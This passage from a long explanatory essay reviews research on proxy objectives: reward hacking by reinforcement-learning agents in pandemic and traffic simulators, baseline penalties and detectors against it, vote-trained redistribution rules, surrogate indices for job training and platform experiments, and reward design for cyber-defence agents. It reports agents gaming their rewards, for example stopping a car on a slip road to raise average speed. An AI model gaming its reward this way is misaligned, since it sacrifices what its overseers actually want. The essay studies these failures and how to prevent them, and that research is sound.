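Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They reported results for three detectors on the pandemic task. The best rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one in 88 per cent of pairs, and the worst did so in 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The pandemic test included only 13 agents, and the detector that did best on it scored only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks.

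One could also argue that the larger agents found the better pandemic policy, since they kept both illness and restrictions down. The "true" reward in this experiment is a formula that includes a guess about how much the public resents early restrictions. The experiment reliably shows that an agent will sacrifice whatever its reward omits, but whether the sacrifice was a mistake depends on that guess.

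### Staying close to what governments did

A developer can limit how far the agent departs from a known baseline during training, instead of looking for bad behaviour afterwards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses such a baseline both to define reward hacking and to prevent it. Under its definition, a reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the baseline behaviour leads to. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets a lower true reward than the baseline.

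In their traffic example, an agent controls a few of the cars and maximises average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The agent learns to stop one of its cars on the slip road to a motorway, so the motorway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars, while everyone behind the stopped car waits indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves over the baseline:

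true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under the baseline. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent has moved from the baseline. It is the ratio of how often the agent is in each situation to how often the baseline would be, averaged over the agent's own experience, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any improvement.

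The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare events than the KL divergence. For the nonsense answer that became 10,000 times more common in training, the KL divergence is below 0.1, but the χ² divergence is about 100. In a test on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues did five training runs with each penalty at its best strength. The trained model beat the original in 52 to 54 per cent of comparisons in every run with the χ² penalty, but its win rate fell to 12 per cent in one of the runs with the KL penalty.

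It also matters what the penalty applies to. The usual penalty compares the agent's choices with those the baseline would make in the same situation. But an agent that is only slightly more inclined to tighten the rules each day could reach the strictest stage within weeks. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for reaching situations that the baseline rarely reaches. For the pandemic, their baseline imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that real governments had used. The results were as follows, with higher (less negative) numbers being better:

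| Agent | True reward, median of five runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline behaviour | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, best penalty on choices | −12.20 |
| Trained on the proxy, best penalty on situations | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |

The best penalty prevented the disaster but achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over the baseline, compared with 84 per cent in the traffic simulator. A likely reason is that good pandemic policy was very different from what governments had done, and the penalty discourages such departures.

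The figures also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward. Their theory includes a formula for the strength, but a government would have to know the correlation between its proxy and its true objective to use it. Similarly, a designer who stops training early has to know the angle between the two.

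The choice of which reward to treat as the true one can be subjective. Both studies used the same simulator of a diabetes patient. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the opposite.

### Letting the players vote

Researchers who disagree about what to put in the formula could ask the people who will live under the policy. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained at DeepMind to design a rule for sharing money that players would vote for.

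In each round of the game, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. One player receives 10 coins, and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then determines how it is divided. If everyone gets an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others put in.

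Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes. They then trained the agent to win the votes of these virtual players, tested its rule on new people, added the new data, and repeated the process. In the final test, people played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted for one. The chance of playing the last rounds under a rule equalled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

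The agent's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, and 60.8 per cent against a "libertarian" rule that paid players in proportion to what they put in. It won 54.5 per cent against its closest competitor, a "liberal egalitarian" rule that paid players according to the fraction of their coins they put in. Those two rules were statistically tied when the starting amounts were most unequal. The agent's rule was also roughly liberal egalitarian, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 63.3 per cent of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

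But popularity is also a proxy. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority", in which a majority votes itself benefits at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections for minorities into the objective. The rich player in their game had some protection because the others needed that player's contributions, but a minority that the majority doesn't depend on would not have this protection.

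The votes were also unusually well informed, because the players had just experienced both rules in full, in a game that took less than half an hour. Someone voting on a transit system would have to rely on forecasts, and many of the people it would serve are too young to vote. Under those conditions, an agent that maximises votes has an incentive to make its plans look good in the short run, which is the same problem as with satisfaction ratings. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to develop proposals, and leave the decision to elected representatives.

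### Where the simulated citizens come from

Koster and colleagues also trained a second agent on virtual players that learned to maximise their own earnings, like the workers in the AI Economist. Its rule lost to the original agent's, which won 57.2 per cent of the vote. When starting amounts were unequal, the second agent's rule gave most of the money to the three poorer players. Real rich players stopped contributing in response, and everyone was worse off. With equal starting amounts, the two rules did about equally well. Agents that adapt rationally can therefore be a poor guide to how people adapt, especially when people may feel that a rule is unfair.

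Imitating people has the opposite weakness. A network that copies how people behaved under earlier rules may wrongly predict how they will behave under a new one, which is the Lucas critique again. Koster and colleagues addressed this by going back to real people after each round of training. That is practical for a short online game, but a government would need years to observe the response to each new tax.

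Language models offer another way to simulate citizens. A researcher can ask one to answer as a nurse with two children or as a retired landlord, and its answers may include resentment, habit and confusion, which the AI Economist's workers lack. But a plausible answer is not evidence of what a real nurse would do. Even if the model correctly predicts the effects of a famous reform, its training data may have described them. A better test would use a reform whose results came out after the training data ended, and compare the predicted response with the real one. None of the tax, pandemic or redistribution studies above compared its predictions with the results of a policy that a government had carried out, though estimates from real programmes, such as job training, would make this possible.

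## Judging long-run effects by short-run measures: job training and online platforms

A government that tries out a programme learns how real people respond, but it has to wait to see the long-run effects. Job training may raise employment for a year and then make no difference, or it may keep people out of work at first and help them a decade later. Economists and online platforms both deal with such delays by using early measurements to predict the later result. In some cases they also waited for the later result, so there is evidence on how often the predictions were right.

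### Predicting the result instead of waiting for it

The simplest early measure is a short-run version of the outcome, such as employment in the first year. This measure is misleading whenever an effect fades or grows. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) correct for this by combining several early measures into one prediction of the long-run outcome. They call the early measures surrogates, a term from medicine, where researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

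The method needs two sets of data. One comes from a recent experiment, in which researchers know who took part in the programme and how everyone did in the short run, but not how they did in the long run. The other is older data on people whose short-run and long-run results are both on record. The researchers don't need to know whether anyone in the older data took part in a programme. They then take three steps:

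1. In the older data, estimate the average long-run outcome of people with given short-run results and a given background (age, schooling, past earnings and so on). This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated people from the average index of the treated people.

If Y is the long-run outcome, S the short-run results and X the background, the index is

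m(S, X) = average of Y in the older data, given S and X,

and the predicted effect of the programme is

average of m(S, X) among the treated − average of m(S, X) among the untreated.

When the index is a weighted sum of the short-run measures and participants are chosen at random, this simplifies to g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + …, where Δ₁ is the programme's effect on the first measure and g₁ is that measure's weight. Suppose a programme raises employment after one year by 8 percentage points. In the older data, each extra point of employment after one year is associated with an extra half point after ten years. The predicted long-run gain is 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points.

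The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that treated and untreated people with the same background do not differ in any other way that affects their results. Surrogacy requires the short-run measures to capture the programme's whole effect on the long-run outcome, so that learning whether a person took part would not change a prediction based on their background and short-run results. Comparability requires that people with the same background and short-run results have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in the experiment as in the older data.

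Researchers can ensure unconfoundedness by assigning participation at random. But they can't use the method's data to check surrogacy or comparability, because neither dataset records both participation and the long-run outcome.

Using more measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. If the older data come from informative adverts, clicks and sales are correlated. A clickbait advert, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, would have high predicted sales but sell nothing. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave. But this helps less if an agent is trying to maximise the index, because the agent would also gain by lengthening visits, for instance by making prices hard to find.

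### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of GAIN in the late 1980s, and other researchers later followed the participants for nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside County, the treatment group had 4,405 people and the control group 1,040. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

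Athey and colleagues then set Riverside's long-run results aside and tried to predict them. They built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had taken part in the programme there. The short-run measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with the simpler assumption that the average effect so far will last. Both are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

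| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the true 6.4 points, while the average effect over those quarters was nearly twice that. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, and the older data reflected how much early employment tends to fade. The programme raised earnings by $249 a quarter. After six quarters, the index predicted $239, while the average effect so far was $327.

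The prediction was slightly easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that the index already had. In the other 30 quarters, the programme raised employment by about 5.3 points, and the index implies about 5.0, which is still very accurate. However, Athey and colleagues already knew the nine-year result when they singled out six quarters. With three quarters of data, the index's estimate was about a third too low, and its standard error of 0.4 did not reflect this error. A researcher without the nine-year results could have waited to see whether the estimate stabilised, but that would have taken another year or more.

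The index gives smaller standard errors than nine years of real data because it leaves out later ups and downs that the short-run measures don't predict. But the standard errors cover only chance variation, not the possibility that an assumption is false. Athey and colleagues calculated what the six quarters of data imply without each assumption. Without surrogacy, the true effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points, and without comparability, anywhere from −7.6 to 19.4. Both ranges include negative effects, so the claim that the programme helped depends on both assumptions.

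Athey and colleagues had the long-run results, so they could test both assumptions directly. Surrogacy held up well. Among people with the same background and the same first six quarters, long-run employment was only 0.4 points higher in the treatment group, with a standard error of 0.8. Comparability did not hold, since people in Riverside did 1.1 points worse in the long run than similar people in the other counties, a gap of about three standard errors. The index probably still worked because the subtraction in its last step cancels any error that is the same for treated and untreated people, such as a uniform 1.1-point shortfall in Riverside. It would not cancel a gap that depended on people's short-run results.

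The test also favoured the index in one respect, because the older data came from trials of the same programme in the same state and so included people who had received similar help. However, Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other counties put more weight on training.

### When the prediction has the wrong sign

Suppose the invented programme from earlier also urges people to take any job at once, and some of them give up a nursing course to do so. Employment after one year rises by 8 points, and the index predicts a gain of 4 points after ten years. But the lost qualifications lower employment after ten years by 5 points, so the real effect is 4 − 5 = −1 point. The researchers measured nothing in the first year that reflects this loss. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a programme improves a short-run measure that is associated with better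 long-run results, yet makes the long-run result worse. A larger experiment would not help, because it would only make the prediction of 4 points more precise.

The paradox can also arise when the short-run measures capture everything the treatment does. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen at a streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so estimates from past data exaggerate how much extra viewing reduces cancellations. Suppose a new feature adds 30 minutes of viewing a week for the 80 per cent of subscribers who would hardly ever cancel. The other 20 per cent find it annoying and watch 10 minutes less, and one in twenty of them cancels. Average viewing rises by 22 minutes a week, so the index predicts fewer cancellations, but the service has lost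 1 per cent of its subscribers. The prediction can be wrong even if the feature is randomly assigned, because random assignment only makes the users who get the feature comparable with those who don't. People who watch a lot still differ from people who watch little.

A hidden cause of this kind may have distorted the index for Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) compares the index's predictions with the results of a randomised trial after four years. In the trial, Job Corps raised weekly earnings by $15.30, but the index predicted only $7.05. It raised the share of weeks in work by 2.87 percentage points, but the index predicted 0.80. Young people earn little during training, and in ordinary data low early earnings go with low later earnings, partly because less able people earn less at both times.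 The temporary loss of pay therefore lowered the prediction, even though the training led to higher pay later.

The trial's own estimates are noisy. The standard error for weekly earnings was $5.49, so a true effect of $7.05 can't be ruled out. The index also failed a direct test of surrogacy, which is better evidence against it. Among people with the same background and short-run results, those who had been offered or given the programme earned $8.60 a week more after four years, with a standard error of $4.29. Hung and Chen get a much better estimate, $16.43, by using further measures as clues to hidden ability, but its standard error is $7.92. Adding those measures to the ordinary index hardly changed its estimate.

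The two training studies suggest that the index works better for programmes that quickly put people into jobs than for programmes that keep them in a classroom. A government that used it to choose between the two kinds of programme would be biased towards quick jobs. The bias can also affect what gets studied. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) cites evidence from cancer research that scientists prefer to study treatments whose benefits they can measure early.

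An organisation that has run many experiments can avoid the problem of hidden causes. It can compare how cancellations changed in past experiments that raised viewing and in those that didn't, rather than comparing people who watch a lot with people who watch little. Each experiment assigned people to groups at random, so free time can't explain the difference.

But most experiments have tiny effects, and then chance creates a false pattern. If one group happens to contain more people with free time, it will show both more viewing and fewer cancellations, even if the new feature does nothing. Bibaut and colleagues deal with this by splitting the participants of each experiment into two halves. In the simplest case, the long-run change for each unit of short-run change is

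b = sum of (S₁ × Y₂) / sum of (S₁ × S₂),

where S₁ is an experiment's effect on viewing in one half, S₂ and Y₂ are its effects on viewing and retention in the other half, and the sums run over all past experiments. A lucky draw in one half says nothing about the other, so the false pattern averages out. The method still needs the short-run measures to capture the effect in some way, directly or through a related measure. It would not have detected the abandoned nursing courses. It also needs a large stock of past experiments, which a streaming service has and a transport ministry does not.

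### What the platforms found

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. In a typical experiment, or A/B test, a random group of users gets a changed version of the product for a few days or weeks. The company cares about results over quarters or years, so it has to extrapolate. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

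Most of the experts did not consider sign reversals a common problem. In a sign reversal, a change that looks good in the short run turns out to be bad, or the other way round. They thought published work makes reversals seem more common than they are because reversals make better stories. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the gain in daily users shrank from 7 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

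The best figures come from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 200 past A/B tests of recommendation algorithms with 1,098 test arms, each a changed version of the product. For about 95 per cent of the arms, an index built from the first 14 days would have led to the same conclusion as the results measured after 63 days.

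That sounds better than it is, because most changes had no detectable effect. About 79 per cent of the arms showed no significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no effect" would have been right equally often. The results for the changes worth launching are more informative. Of the arms that the index would have launched, 79 per cent also showed a significant benefit at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. The index identified 65 per cent of all the arms with a significant benefit at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing some good changes is acceptable, because a company would need only about 53 per cent more tests to find as many improvements, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many tests.

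Two months is also not very long. The best-known reversals mostly took longer to appear, and many of them involve the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
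| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

In each case, worse content or more interruptions increased use for a while but gradually led people to use the service less. The experts said reversals are more common in two other areas, games and pricing. Games companies can extract more money from players until the players leave, and price experiments can go wrong when customers differ in how far ahead they book.

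One workshop participant described a further danger, which the paper calls "metric gaming". Suppose a platform finds that users who are active 7 days after joining an experiment also tend to be active after 60 days. A team that wants to raise activity on day 7 could send everyone a notification every seven days. Many people would open the app on day 7, but the team would have no reason to expect them back two months later. This is causal Goodhart, because the notifications raise the measure without changing what made it predict later activity. The experts generally agreed that an index works only for experiments similar to those used to build it, and that it goes out of date as teams change what they try.

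Many of the paper's authors work for the platforms, including Pinterest, Netflix, Meta and Google, and Zhang and colleagues used Netflix's own tests. Their employers benefit from short experiments and from a reputation for caring about the long run. But hardly anyone else has the data, and the researchers published several embarrassing cases. The claim that reversals are rare still rests mostly on a shared impression among people in the industry, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Platforms also tend to stop experiments early if the effect is very large, so long-running experiments are not a representative sample.

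### Discounts for newspaper subscribers

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) had an algorithm use an index to make a separate choice for each customer, whereas a launch decision picks one of two versions of a product for everybody. The *Boston Globe* wanted to give discounts to digital subscribers who might otherwise cancel, but not to those who would stay anyway. In August 2018, it cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 subscribers, chosen at random but with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. Yang and colleagues used the results to train rules for deciding who gets a discount, and judged the rules by revenue over 18 months.

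Discount rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than giving nobody a discount. Rules that maximised an index combining early revenue with records of which sections of the newspaper people read did do detectably better, unless the index used only one month of data. This is probably because early revenue includes the full cost of a discount, about $15.50 within eight weeks, but misses much of the benefit of keeping a subscriber, which builds up over the following months.

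This seems to conflict with the platforms' experience that the short-run version of the outcome is often hard to beat. But Sigerson and colleagues list revenue as an exception when a company can trade it against future use, as it does with a discount. Knowing whether a proxy has worked elsewhere is less useful than knowing whether the decision involves a sacrifice now for a gain later. Many public investments involve that kind of sacrifice. A transit authority that judged a new line by its first two years would count the construction noise and disrupted bus routes, but hardly any of the homes and businesses that later grow up around the stations.

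Yang and colleagues also explain why an index can lead to good decisions even if its estimates are wrong. To choose between a discount and no discount, the newspaper only needs to know which is better for a given kind of subscriber, not by how much. Predicting a gain of $60 when the true gain is $20 doesn't change the choice, but predicting a gain of $5 when the discount would lose $5 does. Errors are therefore most likely to lead to the wrong choice when the true effect is close to zero.

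The results are encouraging but imprecise. The rule trained on six months of data earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than a rule trained on actual 18-month revenue. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of $24 to a gain of $5. The often-quoted benefit of $4–5 million over three years relies on the index's predictions of three-year revenue, so it is not independent evidence that the index works. The newspaper's owner paid for part of the research.

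### From choosing a change to training an agent

A developer could use a surrogate index as the reward for an agent, but the evidence from the platforms is little help in predicting the result, because choosing between two versions of a product is very weak optimisation. Measured by KL divergence, as in the gold-model experiments, picking the better-scoring of two random options comes to 0.19, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000. The people who design product changes also know what they are proposing, and the experts at the workshop thought these designers were right to overrule an index when they had reason to distrust it.

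Rare reversals are also a much bigger problem for an agent that searches for the highest score. Suppose 98 out of 100 possible changes bring a lasting improvement of at most 1 per cent. The other two, like clickbait, bring a short-run gain of 3 per cent and a long-run loss of 1 per cent. If a company tests the changes one at a time, the short-run result will have the right sign 98 per cent of the time, but an agent that picks the change with the best short-run result will always choose one of those two. A low rate of reversals among ordinary changes therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate among the changes an agent would choose.

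The Netflix data may include extreme errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the differences between the index and the 63-day results had heavier tails than a bell curve, and errors like that can make strong selection fail. The evidence is only suggestive, because the differences include chance variation in the 63-day results and the effects of the changes also had heavy tails.

A platform's many decisions may also add up to stronger optimisation than any one of them. A company that makes 1,000 independent choices between two options, always on the same short-run measure, reaches a total KL divergence of about 190. If each choice slightly favours habit over usefulness, the product could drift a long way even though no single experiment looks wrong. Sigerson and colleagues deliberately leave out the combined effect of many changes, so their finding that reversals are rare doesn't show whether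 such drift happens.

A platform can check its short-run measures by running some experiments for a long time, keeping a random group of users on the old version for a year or two and comparing them with everyone else. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few such experiments are enough to test an index, though building an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. Engineers have to maintain the old version, and its users miss out on improvements. Athey and colleagues hope to share the burden by building a public library of indices, with a record of which long-run results each one has matched.

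For an agent, the check would have to cover the agent's own choices. A long experiment on last year's notifications doesn't show that an index will still predict long-run outcomes once a system has learned to exploit it. The developer would need new long-run results after each substantial round of training, which brings back much of the delay. Public policy adds further difficulties. Unlike a training course, a tax or a change to a ranking algorithm stays in force and continues to affect people after the short-run measurement, so surrogacy in its original form fails. A city also has only one transit system, so it can't test a change by dividing people into two random groups, as a platform can.

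A long experiment also can't show that the company measured the right thing. The platforms' long-run outcomes are mostly retention, activity and revenue, which are themselves proxies for benefit to users. People often keep using a service because it is good for them, but they also stay out of habit, because their friends are there, or because they forgot to cancel. At Facebook, two years were long enough to show that weaker protection against clickbait reduced activity. If it had permanently increased activity, the result would have counted as a success whether or not users were better off. To find out whether they were, a platform would have to measure something other than how much people use it.

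## Training agents to defend a computer network

Christiano and colleagues considered securing a large computer network a task beyond human scale. Researchers have still trained many agents to do it, mostly in simulators called cyber gyms. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) reports that at least 32 of these simulators existed by 2025. A simulator records which machines the attacker actually controls, so researchers can compare an agent's reward with what happened on the network.

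Network defence has no natural score. A game of chess ends with a result, but a defender has to keep attackers out indefinitely. The defender also cannot see most of the network, so a lack of alerts can mean either that nobody has broken in or that somebody has done so undetected. Defensive actions also disrupt the network's users. Wiping a machine and restoring it from a clean copy removes an attacker, but it interrupts whoever was using the machine, even if the alert was false. Any score therefore has to weigh downtime against the risk of a break-in, and a hospital and an online shop would weigh them differently.

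### Putting a price on every event

Yawning Titan is the simplest of the three simulators discussed here. Bates and colleagues arranged its network of machines in a line. The attacker enters at a fixed machine and can spread only from machines it already controls. It attacks on 90 per cent of steps, and every attack succeeds. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or, in some experiments, place a decoy to stop an attack in advance.

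CAGE 2, built for a public competition, has 13 machines in three sections separated by firewalls. The attacker starts among the users' computers and must get through the enterprise section to disrupt an operational server. In the more elaborate CAGE 4, five agents defend the network together, many actions take several steps, and simulated users lose work when something breaks.

These simulators normally come with a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback on many different events, often at every step. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write the CAGE 2 reward for one step as

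−0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i.

Here h is the number of ordinary machines the attacker controls, one of which carries no penalty, and s is the number of servers it controls. The defender also loses 1 point for restoring a machine (r = 1) and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server (i = 1). If the attacker controls three ordinary machines and one server while the defender restores a machine, the reward is −2.2.

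Dense rewards make learning faster because the agent finds out sooner whether an action helped, but someone has to choose the value of each reward. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) lists several biases in the CAGE 2 reward. For example, restoring a user's computer carries the same penalty as leaving it to the attacker for ten steps. This discourages the agent from cleaning users' computers, although the attacker has to pass through them to reach the server. An agent trained on this reward made about 57 of its 86 restores per episode in the enterprise section and only 16 on users' computers. The penalty for leaving a machine to the attacker is also the same 0.1 points for an ordinary machine in the operational section as for a user's computer, even though the operational machine is much closer to the server. If an attacker took that route, the defender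 would lose very few points until just before the disruption.

### Rewarding only a clean network

A sparse reward instead depends on only one or two situations. Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines. They also varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first in each step. For every combination they trained 25 agents from different random starting points, then tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

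The rewards use different scales, so comparing agents by the reward they earned would be meaningless. The simulator also calculates rewards from the state of the network at the end of a step, which hides some break-ins. Suppose the attacker has three machines during a step and the defender restores one of them before the step ends. The reward then reflects two compromised machines. Bates and colleagues instead use a ground-truth score,

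score = max(machines compromised during the step, machines compromised at its end),

which is 3 in this example. Lower scores are better. The averages below cover all network sizes and turn orders, with decoys available:

| Reward | Points per step | Ground-truth score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
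| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, with charges for actions | 6.21 |
| Simple dense | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 |

The figure for the complex dense reward may be too low, since the paper's breakdowns by network size and by turn order both average 7.6. Either way, agents trained with the two rewards for a clean network did far better than those trained with the dense rewards. The two groups ranked in the same order with a different learning algorithm.

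Under the sparse negative reward, an agent that saves one machine on a network of 50 gets the same reward as an agent that saves all of them. Once an agent can reliably save one, further improvement doesn't change its reward, even though it is still a poor defender. When the attacker moved first, agents trained this way earned an average reward of 0.0, the highest possible, while 9.3 machines were compromised. A reward for a clean network avoids this problem because each episode starts with a clean network, so the agent receives the reward immediately and loses it as soon as one machine is compromised.

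The reason the dense rewards did badly is less clear. If the attacker moves first, a defender can clean up before each step ends, which earns the highest possible score under both the simple dense reward and the sparse positive one. Agents trained on the dense reward still averaged 4.1 compromised machines in this setting, compared with 0.9 for the sparse positive reward. The best behaviour is the same under both rewards, so the dense-reward agents did worse because they failed to learn it, not because of Goodhart's law. Bates and colleagues used mostly default training settings, and better settings might narrow the gap. They found that adding a constant to the sparse positive reward had a large effect on learning until they modified the algorithm, even though the constant doesn't change which behaviour is best.

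Sparse rewards can also be harder to learn from than dense ones. In the 2025 experiments, when the defender moved first and had no decoys, the network was clean at the end of a step only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10 per cent of the time. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward left an average of 3.9, 7.0 and 12.7 machines compromised on networks of 10, 20 and 50 machines, compared with 1.8, 2.9 and 8.3 for agents trained on the simple dense reward. With the modified algorithm, all 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward reached the best possible result on the ten-machine network, so the worse results were probably also a failure of learning.

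The ground-truth score measures break-ins but ignores disruption to users, so it too is only a proxy for a well-run network. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on either reward for a clean network restored a machine on all 100 steps. Bates and colleagues count this behaviour as optimal, since it limits the attacker to 0.9 machines on average, the lowest possible score in that setting. But the attacker always enters at the same machine, and anyone who depended on that machine would get hardly any work done.

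### Are sparse rewards safer?

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more effective agents with less risky behaviour, but their results in CAGE 2 support only part of that conclusion. In CAGE 2, the sparse positive reward gives a point when no machine is compromised and the attacker is confined to the users' section. The sparse positive-negative reward does the same but also subtracts a point when the attacker disrupts the operational server.

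| Per-episode result, except the first two rows | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Upper risk bound on that score | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to enterprise machines or the operational server | 1.6 | 6.7 | 29.9 |
| Privileged access to users' computers | 20.6 | 22.2 | 4.2 |
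| Restores | 66 | 75 | 86 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive reward get a slightly better average ground-truth score, but this average weights all machines equally, so a receptionist's laptop counts as much as the server the attacker is trying to reach.

The upper risk bound, which describes the worst 5 per cent of results, is about 50 per cent higher for the sparse positive reward than for the standard one. An organisation that can withstand many small break-ins but not a single large one should care more about this bound than about the average.

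Disruptions of the operational server are the closest measure of the attacker's goal. The standard reward deducts 10 points for each disruption, and agents trained on it learned to prevent almost all of them. The attacker disrupted the server about nine times as often against agents trained on the sparse positive reward, though still only about once in four episodes.

Privileged access, which gives the attacker control over a machine's settings and data, shows how far an intrusion has progressed. The sparse positive reward looks much better by this measure. Agents trained on it mostly kept the attacker among the users' computers, whereas agents trained on the standard reward often let it take over enterprise machines and stopped it just short of its target. Bates and colleagues suggest that sacrificing enterprise machines may be the best way to protect the operational server above all else,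 but they call this untenable on a real network. They are probably right if the enterprise machines hold customer records, but the standard reward may have produced the better defender if the operational server controls a water supply and the other machines hold little of value.

So the sparse positive reward is safer if safety means keeping intruders out of most of the network, but less safe if it means protecting one critical server. Both kinds of agent did well on what their reward emphasised. Agents trained on the sparse negative reward were the exception. In CAGE 2, that reward takes away a point only when the attacker disrupts the operational server, yet these agents allowed 4.93 disruptions per episode, more than any others.

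The figures for disruptions also deserve some caution. Bates and colleagues also scored the agents with the standard CAGE 2 reward, and the sparse positive-negative agents did better than the sparse positive ones, at −1.01 against −1.37 per step. This seems inconsistent with the disruption figures, because the sparse positive-negative agents allowed nine times as many disruptions, each with a 10-point penalty, and also restored more machines.

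### Servers that the reward leaves out

Mujtaba and colleagues added three servers to CAGE 2 (one for a database, one for a website and one for checking passwords). They trained agents on a reward that left out these servers, then tested the agents against an attacker that targeted them. The agents never chose an action that protected the servers. Damage to the servers was 0.61 on a weighted scale, the same as for a defender that watched the network and did nothing. Pan and colleagues' pandemic agent likewise did poorly on political cost, which its reward omitted.

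To correct this without retraining, Mujtaba and colleagues propose "adaptive policy shaping" (a "policy" is an agent's behaviour). The trained agent chooses the actions until it observes that the attacker has hit a listed server. A hand-written rule then takes over, favouring actions that protect the servers the operator cares about. When the aim was to keep data confidential, the method reduced the damage to 0.28, but the ordinary reward worsened from −588 to −970.

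Adding a bonus during training for protecting the servers worked slightly better, with damage of 0.27 and an ordinary reward of −723. But the bonus did not work reliably on larger networks. When the agents had to protect all three kinds of server, those trained with the bonus chose a protective action on 89 per cent of steps with 16 machines, but only 6 per cent with 46. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare for the agents to learn from. The adaptive method still held the damage on the larger network to 0.08, but it saved the listed servers by largely abandoning the rest of the network. Its ordinary reward there was −11,206, worse than the −8,343 of a defender that only watched.

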